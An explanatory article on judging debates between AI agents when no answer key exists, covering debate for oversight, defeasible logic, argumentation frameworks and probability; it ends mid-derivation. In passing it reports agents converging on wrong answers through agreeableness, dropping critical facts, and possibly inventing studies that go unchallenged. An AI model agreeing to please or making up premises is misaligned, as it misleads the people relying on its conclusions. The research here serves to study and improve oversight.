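# Evaluating Debate Between AI Agents When Conclusions Can Be Revised but Not Checked

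## What debate between AI agents is and why some conclusions cannot be checked

In multi-agent debate, two or more large language models exchange arguments about a question before they, or a judge, settle on an answer. Researchers use it to get better answers out of existing models and to help people supervise models that know more than they do. The literature is young. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies, 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025. Most of them test debate on general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where there is an answer key that exists independently of the debate. The evaluator counts how often the debate ends on the correct answer.

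That method fails on a question such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Suppose three agents debate it, one arguing from air quality and road deaths, another from the income of small shops, and the third from the needs of residents who cannot walk far. On Monday they agree that the city should ban cars, with permits for disabled drivers. On Tuesday the same agents, with the same instructions, decide two to one against any ban. The city council wants to know which debate to rely on, but there is no answer key, so it needs some other standard for judging which debate was better.

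### Two forms of debate

Debate between AI agents can mean two procedures with different purposes, as Qian (2026) points out in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*. In debate for answer generation, the agents revise their answers after seeing each other's. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer the question separately. A program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, asks for an updated answer, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds, and the copies almost always converged. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made each copy more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.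 They could measure the improvement because every task had an outside standard, such as the correct sum or a chess engine's rating of a move. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% with debate.

An older form of debate, designed for oversight, uses a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that a human judge could not settle alone. Two debaters state their answers and take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

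Irving and colleagues also gave the idea a mathematical form. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that labels a statement true or false. Left alone with a question $q$, $H$ can handle only questions that are easy to compute. If a debater may supply an argument $x$, and an opponent may answer with any reply $y$, the debater who argues for "yes" can force a win when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

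that is, when some argument survives every possible reply. With more turns the reach grows, and perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe extends far beyond what $H$ could decide or check alone. Counting the primes below a huge number shows how. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They go on halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

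The proof requires the dispute to end on something the judge can settle correctly. A debate about cars might narrow down to whether a thousand quieter homes outweigh two hundred longer walks, which gives $H$ nothing to compute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) partly allows for this by asking judges for probabilities, so that a judge who learns little from a debate can express low confidence. The paper argues that debate stays useful as long as judges are well calibrated, even if it cannot verify every answer. But calibration also depends on an answer key, since it means that answers to which a judge gives 70% turn out right about 70% of the time.

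### Four reasons for a missing answer key

The car question lacks a key for several reasons at once, and they leave an evaluator with different options.

Part of the question is a forecast. Nobody yet knows whether business takings in the affected streets will fall within two years, but sales records will eventually show it. An evaluator can wait for the result, or ask the same kind of question about a city that banned cars earlier, provided the models have had no access to the outcome.

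Other parts have answers that would take too much work to check. Irving and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the large-scale buying of bonds by central banks. They also worry about answers whose flaws are too subtle for a human to notice. A council faces both problems with a long traffic model. Somebody with enough time and expertise could find the error, so an evaluator with a budget can at least pay to have a sample of answers checked.

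Money does not help check an answer that depends on values. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, note that a utilitarian, who judges by the total balance of welfare, and a deontologist, who judges by duties, can reach opposite verdicts from the same facts. Once the values are fixed, something like an answer key may exist again. If the council said how many minutes of extra walking it would trade for a given drop in noise, much of the argument would become a hard calculation.

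Finally, a question may have no single right answer. Qian studied debates on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, chosen for this reason. Qian observes that when no unique answer exists, an agent that keeps its position is not necessarily correct, and one that changes it has not necessarily made an error. A question can still have wrong answers when the reply is free text, as a bad translation shows. The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, thought it "too much to suppose" that all or even most moral problems have a reasonable solution. But the fact that a question depends on values does not prove that it has no right answer. A convinced utilitarian, for example, believes that the choice between utilitarianism and its rivals has a right answer.

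### Revisable conclusions and the existence of a truth

Revisability concerns the support for an answer, while all four reasons concern the answer itself. A conclusion is revisable, or "defeasible" in philosophy, when present arguments reasonably support it but further arguments or evidence, which philosophers call "defeaters", could weaken or remove that support.

Irving and colleagues give a small example in which two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The best-supported destination changes with every statement, so the judge can revise the conclusion each time, even though the facts about how quickly the passport can arrive stay the same throughout.

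Giovannelli and Kent built CHAL, a system in which agents with different philosophical outlooks debate contested topics. They argue that debate is most valuable in "defeasible domains", which their abstract describes as domains where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. When they introduce their experiments, they add that in such domains "no ground-truth answer exists". They may mean only that nobody has an answer key, which would be accurate. Taken literally, the claim does not follow from their description, because a question such as "Does free will exist?", one of their test topics, may have an answer that nobody can verify. The difference matters for evaluation, because a researcher who assumes that there is no true answer has no reason to ask whether a debate moved away from it.

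### What a score can be evidence for

Rawls sorted procedures by how they relate to a correct outcome. The subject was justice, but the sorting carries over to debate.

Rawls uses dividing a cake as an example of *perfect* procedural justice. An equal division is fair whatever procedure people use, and having the person who cuts the cake take the last piece is sure to produce one. A criminal trial is an example of *imperfect* procedural justice. The defendant either committed the offence or did not, so there is an independent criterion for the right verdict, but no rules of evidence guarantee reaching it. Gambling is an example of *pure* procedural justice. No distribution of winnings is correct in advance, and any distribution that results from a series of fair bets is fair because of how it came about.

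Someone who reports a score for the debate about cars could therefore be claiming any of three things. The strongest claim is that the answer is right. Supporting it requires an answer key or a procedure as dependable as the cutting of the cake. Counting primes by debate is such a procedure if both sides play perfectly.

A more modest claim is that the procedure tends towards right answers, as a decent court does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)* adopts this view and defines "debate error" as how far a debate's outcome deviates from the true answer. To support the claim, an evaluator needs a track record on questions with known answers and some reason to expect that the record carries over to questions like car bans.

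The remaining claim is that a fair procedure makes any result acceptable. This claim needs no track record, but the procedure must be fair and, Rawls adds, somebody must actually carry it out. A distribution of money is not fair just because fair bets *could* have produced it. If shopkeepers and residents debated the ban under rules they had accepted, the outcome might have some authority over them. A debate between three language models imitating them shows at most what their own debate might have produced.

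People can also disagree about which claim is being made. Rawls remarks that a utilitarian has an independent standard for every distribution, the net balance of satisfaction, and so regards social institutions as imperfect procedures even where Rawls would like to treat them as pure. A utilitarian on the council would likewise regard the debate about cars as an imperfect procedure.

### Agreement, votes and judges' scores

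Motger and colleagues found that, of 97 debate designs with a formal rule for reaching a result, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required consensus. Both are acceptable ways to end a debate, but they become a problem when evaluators also treat them as signs of quality.

One clear case is the debate in *The Social Laboratory (2025)* over whether the TSA, which screens passengers at American airports, wastes money and should be abolished. The agents' measured agreement rose from 0.715 in the first round to 0.952 and then 1.000, and the paper presents this as "ideal consensus" and a benchmark for successful deliberation. A score of 1.000 means that the agents' final positions matched, and it would have been the same if they had agreed on the opposite policy.

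Agreement can also hide the loss of important facts during a debate. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 710 moral disputes on which human annotators had not reached consensus and 1,044 issues in the news. They broke the background of each case into short factual statements and used GPT-5 to mark as critical those whose omission could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial "yes" or "no". After each of three rounds, the researchers checked which facts still appeared in what the agents wrote. The agents' positions grew more alike as critical facts disappeared. With GPT-4.1 agents on news issues, up to 72% of the critical facts were missing from every agent's text by the end. With Qwen 3.5 agents on the moral disputes, the loss was as low as about 22%.

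These numbers probably overstate the forgetting, since agents may stop repeating a fact that nobody disputes, and human annotators agreed only moderately (0.541) about which facts were critical. The objection to consensus still holds, because Monday's agents would get the same consensus score whether they agreed because the permits answered the worry about disabled residents or because the third agent stopped mentioning those residents.

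On questions with answer keys, researchers have seen agents agree on wrong answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and colleagues, 2025) warns that debate can lower performance when agents cannot resist persuasive but incorrect reasoning. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) found that debate among copies of one model often did worse than a single model working alone on hard benchmarks. Instructions can also easily produce expressed agreement. When Qian told agents to seek common ground, between 70.7% and 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the mix of models, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when agents were told to stress-test the other side. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, an agent's final choice was the same as its first. Scoring these debates by reported agreement would therefore mostly measure the effect of the instruction.

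A majority vote is good evidence of a right answer when the voters are right more often than not and do not share their mistakes. But in 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, all the agents in a debate ran on the same underlying model, which makes shared mistakes likely. On the car question, the vote also depends on which agents are included. Tuesday's result was two to one against the ban, but a designer who added two agents to speak for cyclists and schoolchildren might have reversed it without anyone making a new argument about shops. *KITA AI (2026)*, a system for policy deliberation, avoids this by reporting a failure to converge as a finding, which may be more useful than a vote to a council that has to weigh the shopkeepers' case.

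Unlike a vote, a judge can take the arguments into account. But a judge's score also reflects the judge's own standards, and on a question of values two judges can score the same transcript differently without either being mistaken. Model judges are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to surface cues, according to Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. To compare consensus and model judges' scores with human opinion, they had annotators read 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 on politics, and choose the debate in each pair with the better deliberation. Consensus matched the annotators' choice in 51% to 57% of cases and a model judge's scores matched it in 56% to 63%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. With so few pairs, chance alone could move any of these figures by about twelve percentage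 points. The annotators were also told to disregard whether they agreed with the outcome, so even a perfect match would have shown only that people thought the debate was well conducted, not whether its conclusion was right.

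## Logical theory: when an argument that can be defeated still supports its conclusion

A debate can be polite, thorough and balanced, and still reach a conclusion that its arguments do not support. For decades, logicians have studied when arguments support a conclusion, and their theory can be applied without knowing whether the conclusion is true. Given a set of arguments and the conflicts between them, it identifies which conclusions a reasonable person could accept.

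### Conclusions that more information can overturn

In deductive logic, extra premises never spoil an inference. If a conclusion $p$ follows from a set of premises $\Gamma$, it also follows from $\Gamma$ together with any further premises $\Delta$:

$$\text{if }\Gamma\vDash p,\ \text{then }\Gamma\cup\Delta\vDash p.$$

Logicians call an inference monotonic if adding premises can never undermine it. Defeasible inference is non-monotonic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. Suppose the city council learns that shop takings fell on a street in each of three other cities after those cities banned cars there. It may reasonably infer that takings would fall on its own streets if it banned cars. If it then learns that a recession began in all three cities in the same month, it should withdraw the inference.

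The facts about the three streets have not changed, though. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher John Pollock uses this feature to distinguish defeasible arguments from deductive ones. Anyone who gives up the conclusion of a valid deduction must also give up a premise. But someone who has inferred from seeing only white swans that all swans are white can drop that conclusion after seeing a black one in Australia and still keep every earlier observation. So when an agent changes its conclusion during a debate, the earlier conclusion may still have been the right one to draw from the information it had at the time.

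### Ways to defeat an argument

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the case at hand, and it may leave open whether the conclusion is true.

Pollock continues the swan example to show both. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the generalisation from the white swans. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason to rely on Herbert but gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Once Herbert's objection is defeated, the original generalisation is justified again, which logicians call reinstatement.

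In the debate about cars, news of the recession undercuts the argument from the three streets. A survey showing that most customers arrive on foot would rebut it. The undercut removes one of the council's reasons to expect takings to fall, without giving it any reason to expect them to hold up. A scorer who marks both the undercut and the rebuttal as "objection raised" cannot tell them apart.

ASPIC+, a formal system that the logician Henry Prakken set out in 2010, adds an attack on a premise, called *undermining*. If takings on one of the three streets had risen, that would undermine the argument. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* describes how an ASPIC+ argument starts from a knowledge base and applies strict rules, which capture deductively valid steps, and defeasible rules, which capture presumptions. The user can also rank premises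 and rules by strength. A rebutting or undermining attack then fails if its target is stronger than the attacker.

An evaluator must also choose how to compare the strength of two chains of reasoning. Suppose the case for the ban runs from a rough traffic model to a forecast of fewer injuries, and then to the principle that a city should prevent injuries. The case against runs from good sales data to the principle that a city should protect livelihoods. The "last-link" ordering compares only the final defeasible steps, so the case for the ban wins if the council ranks preventing injuries above protecting livelihoods. The "weakest-link" ordering considers the whole chain, so the case for the ban can lose because the traffic model is rough. Since the verdict can change while the arguments and the ranking of principles stay the same, an evaluator who reports a verdict from ASPIC+ has to report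 the ordering as well.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

These categories describe how an objection works, but they don't help much in finding one. The philosopher Douglas Walton and others collected common patterns of defeasible argument, called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each that expose the usual ways it fails. In the scheme for expert opinion, the premises are that a person is an expert in some field, that the person asserts a claim, and that the claim belongs to that field. The conclusion is that the claim is plausibly true.

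Suppose that an opponent of the car ban cites an economist who expects shop takings to fall. The critical questions might turn up these problems:

| Critical question | Possible answer | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is the economist a credible expert? | The economist has no relevant training. | Undermines a premise |
| Does the claim belong to the economist's field? | The economist studies interest rates. | Undermines a premise |
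| What exactly did the economist assert? | Takings *could* fall, not that they *would*. | Undermines a premise |
| Is the economist trustworthy? | A retailers' association paid for the report. | Undercuts the inference |
| Do other experts agree? | Four other economists expect no fall. | Rebuts the conclusion |
| What evidence supports the claim? | The forecast rests on a single street. | Undercuts the inference |

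Theorists disagree about whether asking such a question is enough to suspend an argument, or whether the person asking must also provide some evidence. If no evidence were required, anyone could stall any argument by asking all six. Either way, an evaluator can use the list to find objections that the opposing agent missed. The list covers only common flaws, so an argument that survives every question may still be flawed in a less common way.

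### Justified now and warranted in the end

So far, an argument has counted as good or bad relative to the objections somebody has produced. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) distinguishes justified beliefs from warranted ones. What an agent is *justified* in believing depends on the information it has received and how far its reasoning has got. A belief is *warranted* if it would still be justified once the agent had completed all possible relevant reasoning.

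This helps explain Monday's and Tuesday's opposite verdicts on the car ban. Each group of agents may have reasoned well and reached a conclusion justified by the arguments it had produced. But if both groups had the same evidence, the opposite conclusions cannot both be warranted, and perhaps neither is, so at least one group stopped before it had found everything relevant.

Warrant also differs from truth. Pollock defines warrant in terms of unlimited reasoning from the evidence at hand, and that evidence may mislead. Before any European had visited Australia, "all swans are white" may have been warranted for Europeans, but it was false. An evaluator can use a debate transcript to try to check whether a conclusion is justified. More debaters or further rounds may bring the debate closer to a warranted conclusion, but nobody can confirm from the transcript that it has reached one.

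A related theory describes how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. It is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. In AGM, the agent should give up as little as possible. Each agent ranks its beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how reluctant it is to lose them. When a new belief contradicts old ones, the agent finds the largest sets of old beliefs that are consistent with the new one and keeps the most entrenched set. If the council learns that the permit scheme would cost twice the estimate, it should revise the budget and keep its beliefs about road deaths. Giovannelli and Kent use this idea in CHAL, whose agents edit single entries in a stored belief instead of rewriting the whole belief.

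An evaluator could use minimal change as a test, since an agent that abandons its whole case over one faulty statistic has revised too much. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two difficulties. The original theory starts with an entrenchment ranking and returns a set of beliefs without a new ranking, so it gives no guidance for a second revision, and most debates have several rounds. The theory also includes a principle, Preservation, that an agent keeps all its beliefs when it learns something consistent with them. News of the recession need not contradict anything the council believed, yet the council should drop its forecast because the news is an undercutting defeater. Where undercutting is common, the rule against losing beliefs unnecessarily can protect beliefs that have lost their support.

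Language models can also revise too little. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on Belief-R, which measures whether models give up earlier conclusions when new evidence calls for it. The model almost never did, a failure that would look like admirable steadiness in a debate. Training it on formal exercises in defeasible reasoning made no difference.

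### Working out which arguments survive

Once there are more than a few objections and replies, it becomes hard to see by eye which arguments still stand. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, made the calculation simple by ignoring what the arguments are about. An *argumentation framework* is a pair

$$AF=(AR,\ \textit{attacks}),\qquad \textit{attacks}\subseteq AR\times AR,$$

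where $AR$ is a set of arguments and *attacks* lists which argument attacks which. A set $S$ of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member. An argument $X$ is *acceptable* with respect to $S$ if $S$ attacks every argument that attacks $X$, so that $S$ defends $X$. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*.

Dung then defines a function that collects everything a set can defend:

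$$F(S)=\{X\in AR : X \text{ is acceptable with respect to } S\}.$$

The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that $F$ leaves unchanged. If there are finitely many arguments, we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying $F$ repeatedly until no new arguments appear. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set.

Take a dispute about a drug:

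- $A$: In a trial, patients who took the drug had more heart attacks, so the drug is harmful.
- $B$: The trial was confounded, because the patients who took the drug were older.
- $C$: A reanalysis compared patients of the same age and still found more heart attacks, so age does not explain the result.

Here $B$ attacks $A$, and $C$ attacks $B$. Nothing attacks $C$, so the empty set defends it and $F(\varnothing)=\{C\}$. Since $C$ attacks the only attacker of $A$, the next step gives $F(\{C\})=\{A,C\}$. Applying $F$ again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is $\{A,C\}$, and the argument that the drug is harmful is accepted.

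Now somebody points out that the reanalysis left out every patient who quit the trial early. Call this $D$, and let it attack $C$. The calculation becomes

$$F(\varnothing)=\{D\},\qquad F(\{D\})=\{B,D\},\qquad F(\{B,D\})=\{B,D\}.$$

$B$ defeats the argument for harm by undercutting the inference from the trial, without adding any information about the drug's effect on the heart. The new extension does not show that the drug is safe, because no argument in the framework supports safety. A debate system that must answer "harmful" or "safe" at this point would have to give an answer that its arguments do not support.

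Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In a single chain, where each new argument attacks the one before it, $A$ stands after an even number of further arguments and falls after an odd number. The drug therefore counts as harmful if the organiser stops the debate after $C$, but not if the organiser allows one more turn, so the verdict can depend on the number of rounds. Real debates branch more, but an evaluator can check for this problem with little extra work by giving the losing side another turn and recomputing the extension.

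### Cautious and permissive standards

The drug dispute had a single outcome at each stage because no attack ran in a circle. Arguments about values often attack each other. Add two of them:

- $V_1$: While the evidence is unsettled, the regulator should withdraw the drug, because preventing harm matters more than relieving pain.
- $V_2$: While the evidence is unsettled, the regulator should leave the drug on sale, because patients should decide which risks to take.

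$V_1$ and $V_2$ attack each other. Starting from the empty set, $F$ again yields $\{B,D\}$ and stops, since nothing in that set defends $V_1$ or $V_2$. But each value argument can defend itself by attacking the other, so there are two preferred extensions, $\{B,D,V_1\}$ and $\{B,D,V_2\}$. Under a cautious standard, which Dung calls sceptical, a reasoner accepts neither value argument, while under a permissive or "credulous" standard, a reasoner may adopt either.

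Two camps that disagree can still support the same conclusion. Suppose that somebody proposes leaving the drug on sale with its present label ($N$), and that others reply that the label must warn of a possible risk wherever the drug remains in stock ($W$). Let $N$ attack $W$. Both camps attack $N$, one because it wants the drug withdrawn and the other because patients cannot decide without information. $W$ therefore belongs to both preferred extensions, but it is not in the grounded extension, which contains neither of the arguments that would defend it. Dung notes that, in general, the preferred extensions can all share arguments that the grounded extension lacks. Membership in every preferred extension is the middle standard of the three, and it may be the most useful for a regulator because it picks out what people can accept whichever side they take.

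Pollock thinks that permissive reasoning about belief is wrong. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, a listener with no other evidence should believe neither, and it would be irrational to decide to believe one of them anyway. Defenders of the permissive standard reply that people have to act. Pollock agrees that it is sensible to choose at random between two equally good picnic sites, but points out that a doctor should not treat a patient for one of two equally likely diseases if the wrong treatment could be dangerous. On this view, the reasoner should record the tie, then decide how to act by separately calculating what each option risks.

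Pollock's examples, however, are about facts. Someone who thinks that no fact settles whether safety outweighs choice could accept the argument about rain and still think a reasonable person could equally well accept $V_1$ or $V_2$. A council can also break the tie by ranking its values. If it puts safety first, the attack by $V_2$ fails, and the grounded extension grows to $\{B,D,V_1,W\}$. The council has to choose the ranking because the framework doesn't provide one.

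### From attacks to strengths

In Dung's framework, an attack either succeeds or fails, so a trivial objection can defeat a strong argument. Several systems that turn model-written arguments into graphs instead give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such system, ArgLLMs. Given a claim, a language model writes an argument for it and an argument against it. In the deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two. The model then gives every argument a starting score, and a fixed formula combines the scores into a strength for the claim. If the strength exceeds 0.5, the system labels the claim true.

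The formula, known as DF-QuAD, first pools the attackers of an argument. If their strengths are $v_1,\dots,v_n$, their joint strength is

$$v_a=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-v_i),$$

and the supporters have a joint strength $v_s$ calculated in the same way. An argument with starting score $v_0$ then ends up with the strength

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_a\ge v_s,\\[2pt] v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s>v_a.\end{cases}$$

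The calculation begins with arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the claim. In the drug dispute, let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each start at 0.8. The strength of $A$ then depends on who has spoken and on how good $D$ is:

| Arguments on the table | Is $A$ in the grounded extension? | Strength of $A$ under DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | No | 0.16 |
| $A$, $B$, $C$ | Yes | 0.67 |
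| $A$, $B$, $C$, and $D$ with score 0.8 | No | 0.26 |
| $A$, $B$, $C$, and $D$ with score 0.2 | No | 0.57 |

A strong $D$ reverses the verdict under both methods, and a weak one does so only in Dung's framework. The other method seems to be an improvement, but its verdict depends on whether a model gave the complaint about missing patients a strength of 0.8 or 0.2.

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 labeled claims, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. ArgLLMs were about as accurate as the same model when it was asked directly, asked for a confidence score, or allowed to reason in writing first. With GPT-4o mini, the best version of ArgLLMs reached 81% on misconceptions, against 79% for written reasoning, and 71% on medical claims, against 72%. With 500 claims per set, differences this small could easily be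 due to chance.

In some versions of the system, the model also gave the claim itself a starting score. In others, the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so only the arguments could move it. With GPT-4o on medical claims, the simpler design was 83% accurate when the model rated the claim and 74% accurate when it did not. The nine-point difference came from the model's own opinion of the claim, which the generated arguments did not fully capture. Without an answer key, an evaluator could not see this difference, and the graph would look equally orderly in either version.

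The better case for ArgLLMs is that a user can contest a verdict in a predictable way. Freedman and colleagues proved that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases that strength. Similar guarantees hold for adding arguments. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user spotted the fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, which corrected the verdict. The graph accurately shows how the scores produced the verdict, but not why the model gave a fallacious argument 0.9.

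Deveci and colleagues describe LLM-ASPIC+, a 2026 system that divides the work differently. A language model interprets the problem and carries out the reasoning steps, and an ASPIC+ program then resolves the conflicts, so the user can inspect the rules and priorities that decided a conflict. It is less clear whether the program also makes answers more accurate, since current models often answer correctly without one when a problem states its rules. On BoardgameQA, a set of puzzles with explicit priorities between sources, Qwen3.5-4B alone answered 92.8% correctly.

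### Finding the argument that made the difference

ArgLLMs work with one model and one claim. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a discussion among several model "experts", which each propose an answer and then write arguments for and against the proposals. A coordinating model scores the arguments, and the program builds a separate tree for each proposed answer. The answer with the greatest final strength wins.

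To find out which argument mattered, the program cuts the link between one argument and whatever it supports or attacks, and then recalculates. The influence of an argument $x$ on an answer $m$ is

$$\Delta(x;m)=\sigma(m)-\sigma^{\ominus x}(m),$$

where $\sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$ is the strength of $m$ after the cut. In the drug dispute with all four starting scores at 0.8, cutting off $D$ raises $A$ from 0.26 to 0.67, so $D$ has an influence of $-0.41$. Cutting off $B$ raises $A$ all the way to 0.8. A council could use the same calculation to learn that its verdict on cars would change without the argument about disabled residents, and then spend its time checking that argument. But the calculation holds everything else still. In a live debate without $D$, another agent might have made the same complaint a round later.

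Another problem is that an agent could win by repeating itself. Under DF-QuAD, two attackers with strength 0.6 have a joint strength of 0.84, even if one merely paraphrases the other. Jin and colleagues therefore measure how similar the wording of each new argument is to what the graph already contains, and discard near-duplicates. This catches repeated sentences more reliably than repeated evidence, because two differently worded arguments would both still add strength even if they rest on the same faulty traffic count.

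They tested the system on seven sets of questions with answer keys, using three experts all running on GPT-4o mini. The baselines were single answers and majority votes over three answers, each with two styles of prompt. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was 88.2% with the graph and 82.6% with the best baseline. On medical questions, a majority vote did slightly better than the graph, at 82.2% against 81.2%. When the experts disagreed, the graph corrected a wrong leading answer more often than it displaced a right one on six of the seven sets. This is better evidence than overall accuracy that the exchange itself contributed something, because it compares the leading answer before and after the arguments were taken into account.

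ARGORA also includes a safeguard against bad graphs. A model judge reads a compressed transcript without seeing the scores, and the system may adopt the judge's preferred answer if the judge is more confident and cutting one link would make the graph agree. With the standard formula, this changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any set. It also makes the explanation harder to interpret, since the system removes a link to match the judge's answer without anyone having found a fault in the argument.

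To test a less tidy problem, Jin and colleagues gave the system a made-up report of a ransomware attack, with four planted inconsistencies. Three experts running on Qwen3-14B found all four and called the report fabricated, while a single copy of the same model and two other models called it real. The experiment used only this one fake report, so a group of agents whose debate made them suspicious of everything would also have passed.

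### Mistakes in the graph

To evaluate an existing debate, a council has to turn the transcript into a graph, and a small mistake in that step can reverse the result. If a model overlooks that $D$ attacks $C$, the conclusion about the drug changes from "not shown to be harmful" back to "harmful".

Deveci and colleagues' ArgGYM tests show how often current models make mistakes of this kind. They contain 1,440 problems built on ASPIC+ theories. A program computes the correct results, so answers can be checked even though the conclusions remain revisable. Models must translate a controlled English description into formal rules, work out which claims stand, find where an argument fails, and change a theory so that a given claim wins or loses. The best of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely. When asked to identify where support for a claim broke down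 and which defeaters were responsible, it earned 93.6% of the partial credit but got only 57.5% of the answers entirely right. An answer that earns most of the partial credit may still miss the attack that decides the verdict.

The models did not include Anthropic's or OpenAI's leading ones, and most of the problems use symbols instead of ordinary prose. A real transcript would probably be harder to formalise, because debaters leave premises unstated and readers can disagree about whether "shops will suffer" attacks the ban or only calls for compensation. ArgLLMs has a related problem, because it asks a model for an attacking argument and records whatever the model returns as an attack. If the argument does not actually attack its target, only a low score can correct the error.

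Models can repair some of their own errors. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) covers a similar task, in which models write programs in answer set programming, a language suited to rules with exceptions. First attempts were often flawed, but recent reasoning models were good at correcting them when given the solver's error messages. A solver can report that a program does not run or has no solution, but it cannot detect that a working program omits the argument about disabled residents, because it receives only the program and not the transcript.

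Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B with the program's verdicts as rewards. On new problems, the model's success rate at changing theories to produce a required result rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, but its success rate at analysing them rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. An agent can evidently become much better at producing defeaters without becoming much better at telling which arguments have been defeated, so skill as a debater is weak evidence of skill as a judge. The program also rewards any permitted change with the right formal effect, without checking whether an added premise is true of anything.

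### False premises and missing objections

The grounded extension of the drug dispute would be the same if the trial in $A$ had never taken place. Dung's definitions treat each argument as a point in a graph, so if a language model invents a study and nobody objects, the invention is accepted. ASPIC+ lets an opponent undermine the premise, but someone still has to do it. In ArgLLMs, the prompt tells the model to consider accuracy and truthfulness when it scores an argument, so the model that may have made up the facts also has to check them. An evaluator can reduce this risk by looking up the cited trial or sales figures, since many premises in a debate about an uncheckable conclusion can be checked.

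It is harder to allow for an objection that nobody made. Formal methods can partly help by testing whether further information could still change the result. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ Under Incomplete Information* develops algorithms for this, prompted by applications in criminal investigation at the Netherlands Police. A verdict is "stable" if no possible addition to the known facts would change it, and a missing fact is "relevant" if finding it out could help make the verdict stable. Deciding stability is coNP-complete under the last-link ordering, which means no known method is fast in every case, and deciding relevance is harder still.

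In the debate about cars, such a test could show that the verdict will hold whatever the pending noise survey finds, but might change with next year's sales figures. The council would then know which result to wait for. But someone first has to list the facts that might come in and the rules that connect them to the conclusion. If nobody has considered that the new barriers might delay ambulances, the algorithm can classify the verdict as stable even though a paramedic could overturn it by reporting such delays at the next council meeting.

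## Probability theory: what changes of belief during a debate can reveal

The council can use logical methods to work out which arguments about the car ban survive, but not how confident to be in light of them. Probability theory limits how a rational person's confidence can change over time, though it cannot supply the right level of confidence without the facts. Without knowing the answer to the question, an evaluator can still check whether some of these limits have been broken.

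### Why a rational person cannot expect to become more confident

Suppose a council officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a car ban would reduce shop takings. Call this hypothesis $H$. The officer is about to read a consultant's forecast, and such forecasts are right 80% of the time, whether or not takings fall. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the officer's new belief if the consultant predicts a fall:

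$$P(H\mid \text{fall predicted})=\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8.$$

If the consultant predicts no fall, the officer's belief drops to 0.2. Before hearing the forecast, the officer considers the two forecasts equally likely, so the average of the two possible future beliefs is 0.5, the same as the officer's current belief.

The same holds for any hypothesis and any piece of evidence $E$ that may or may not turn up:

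$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

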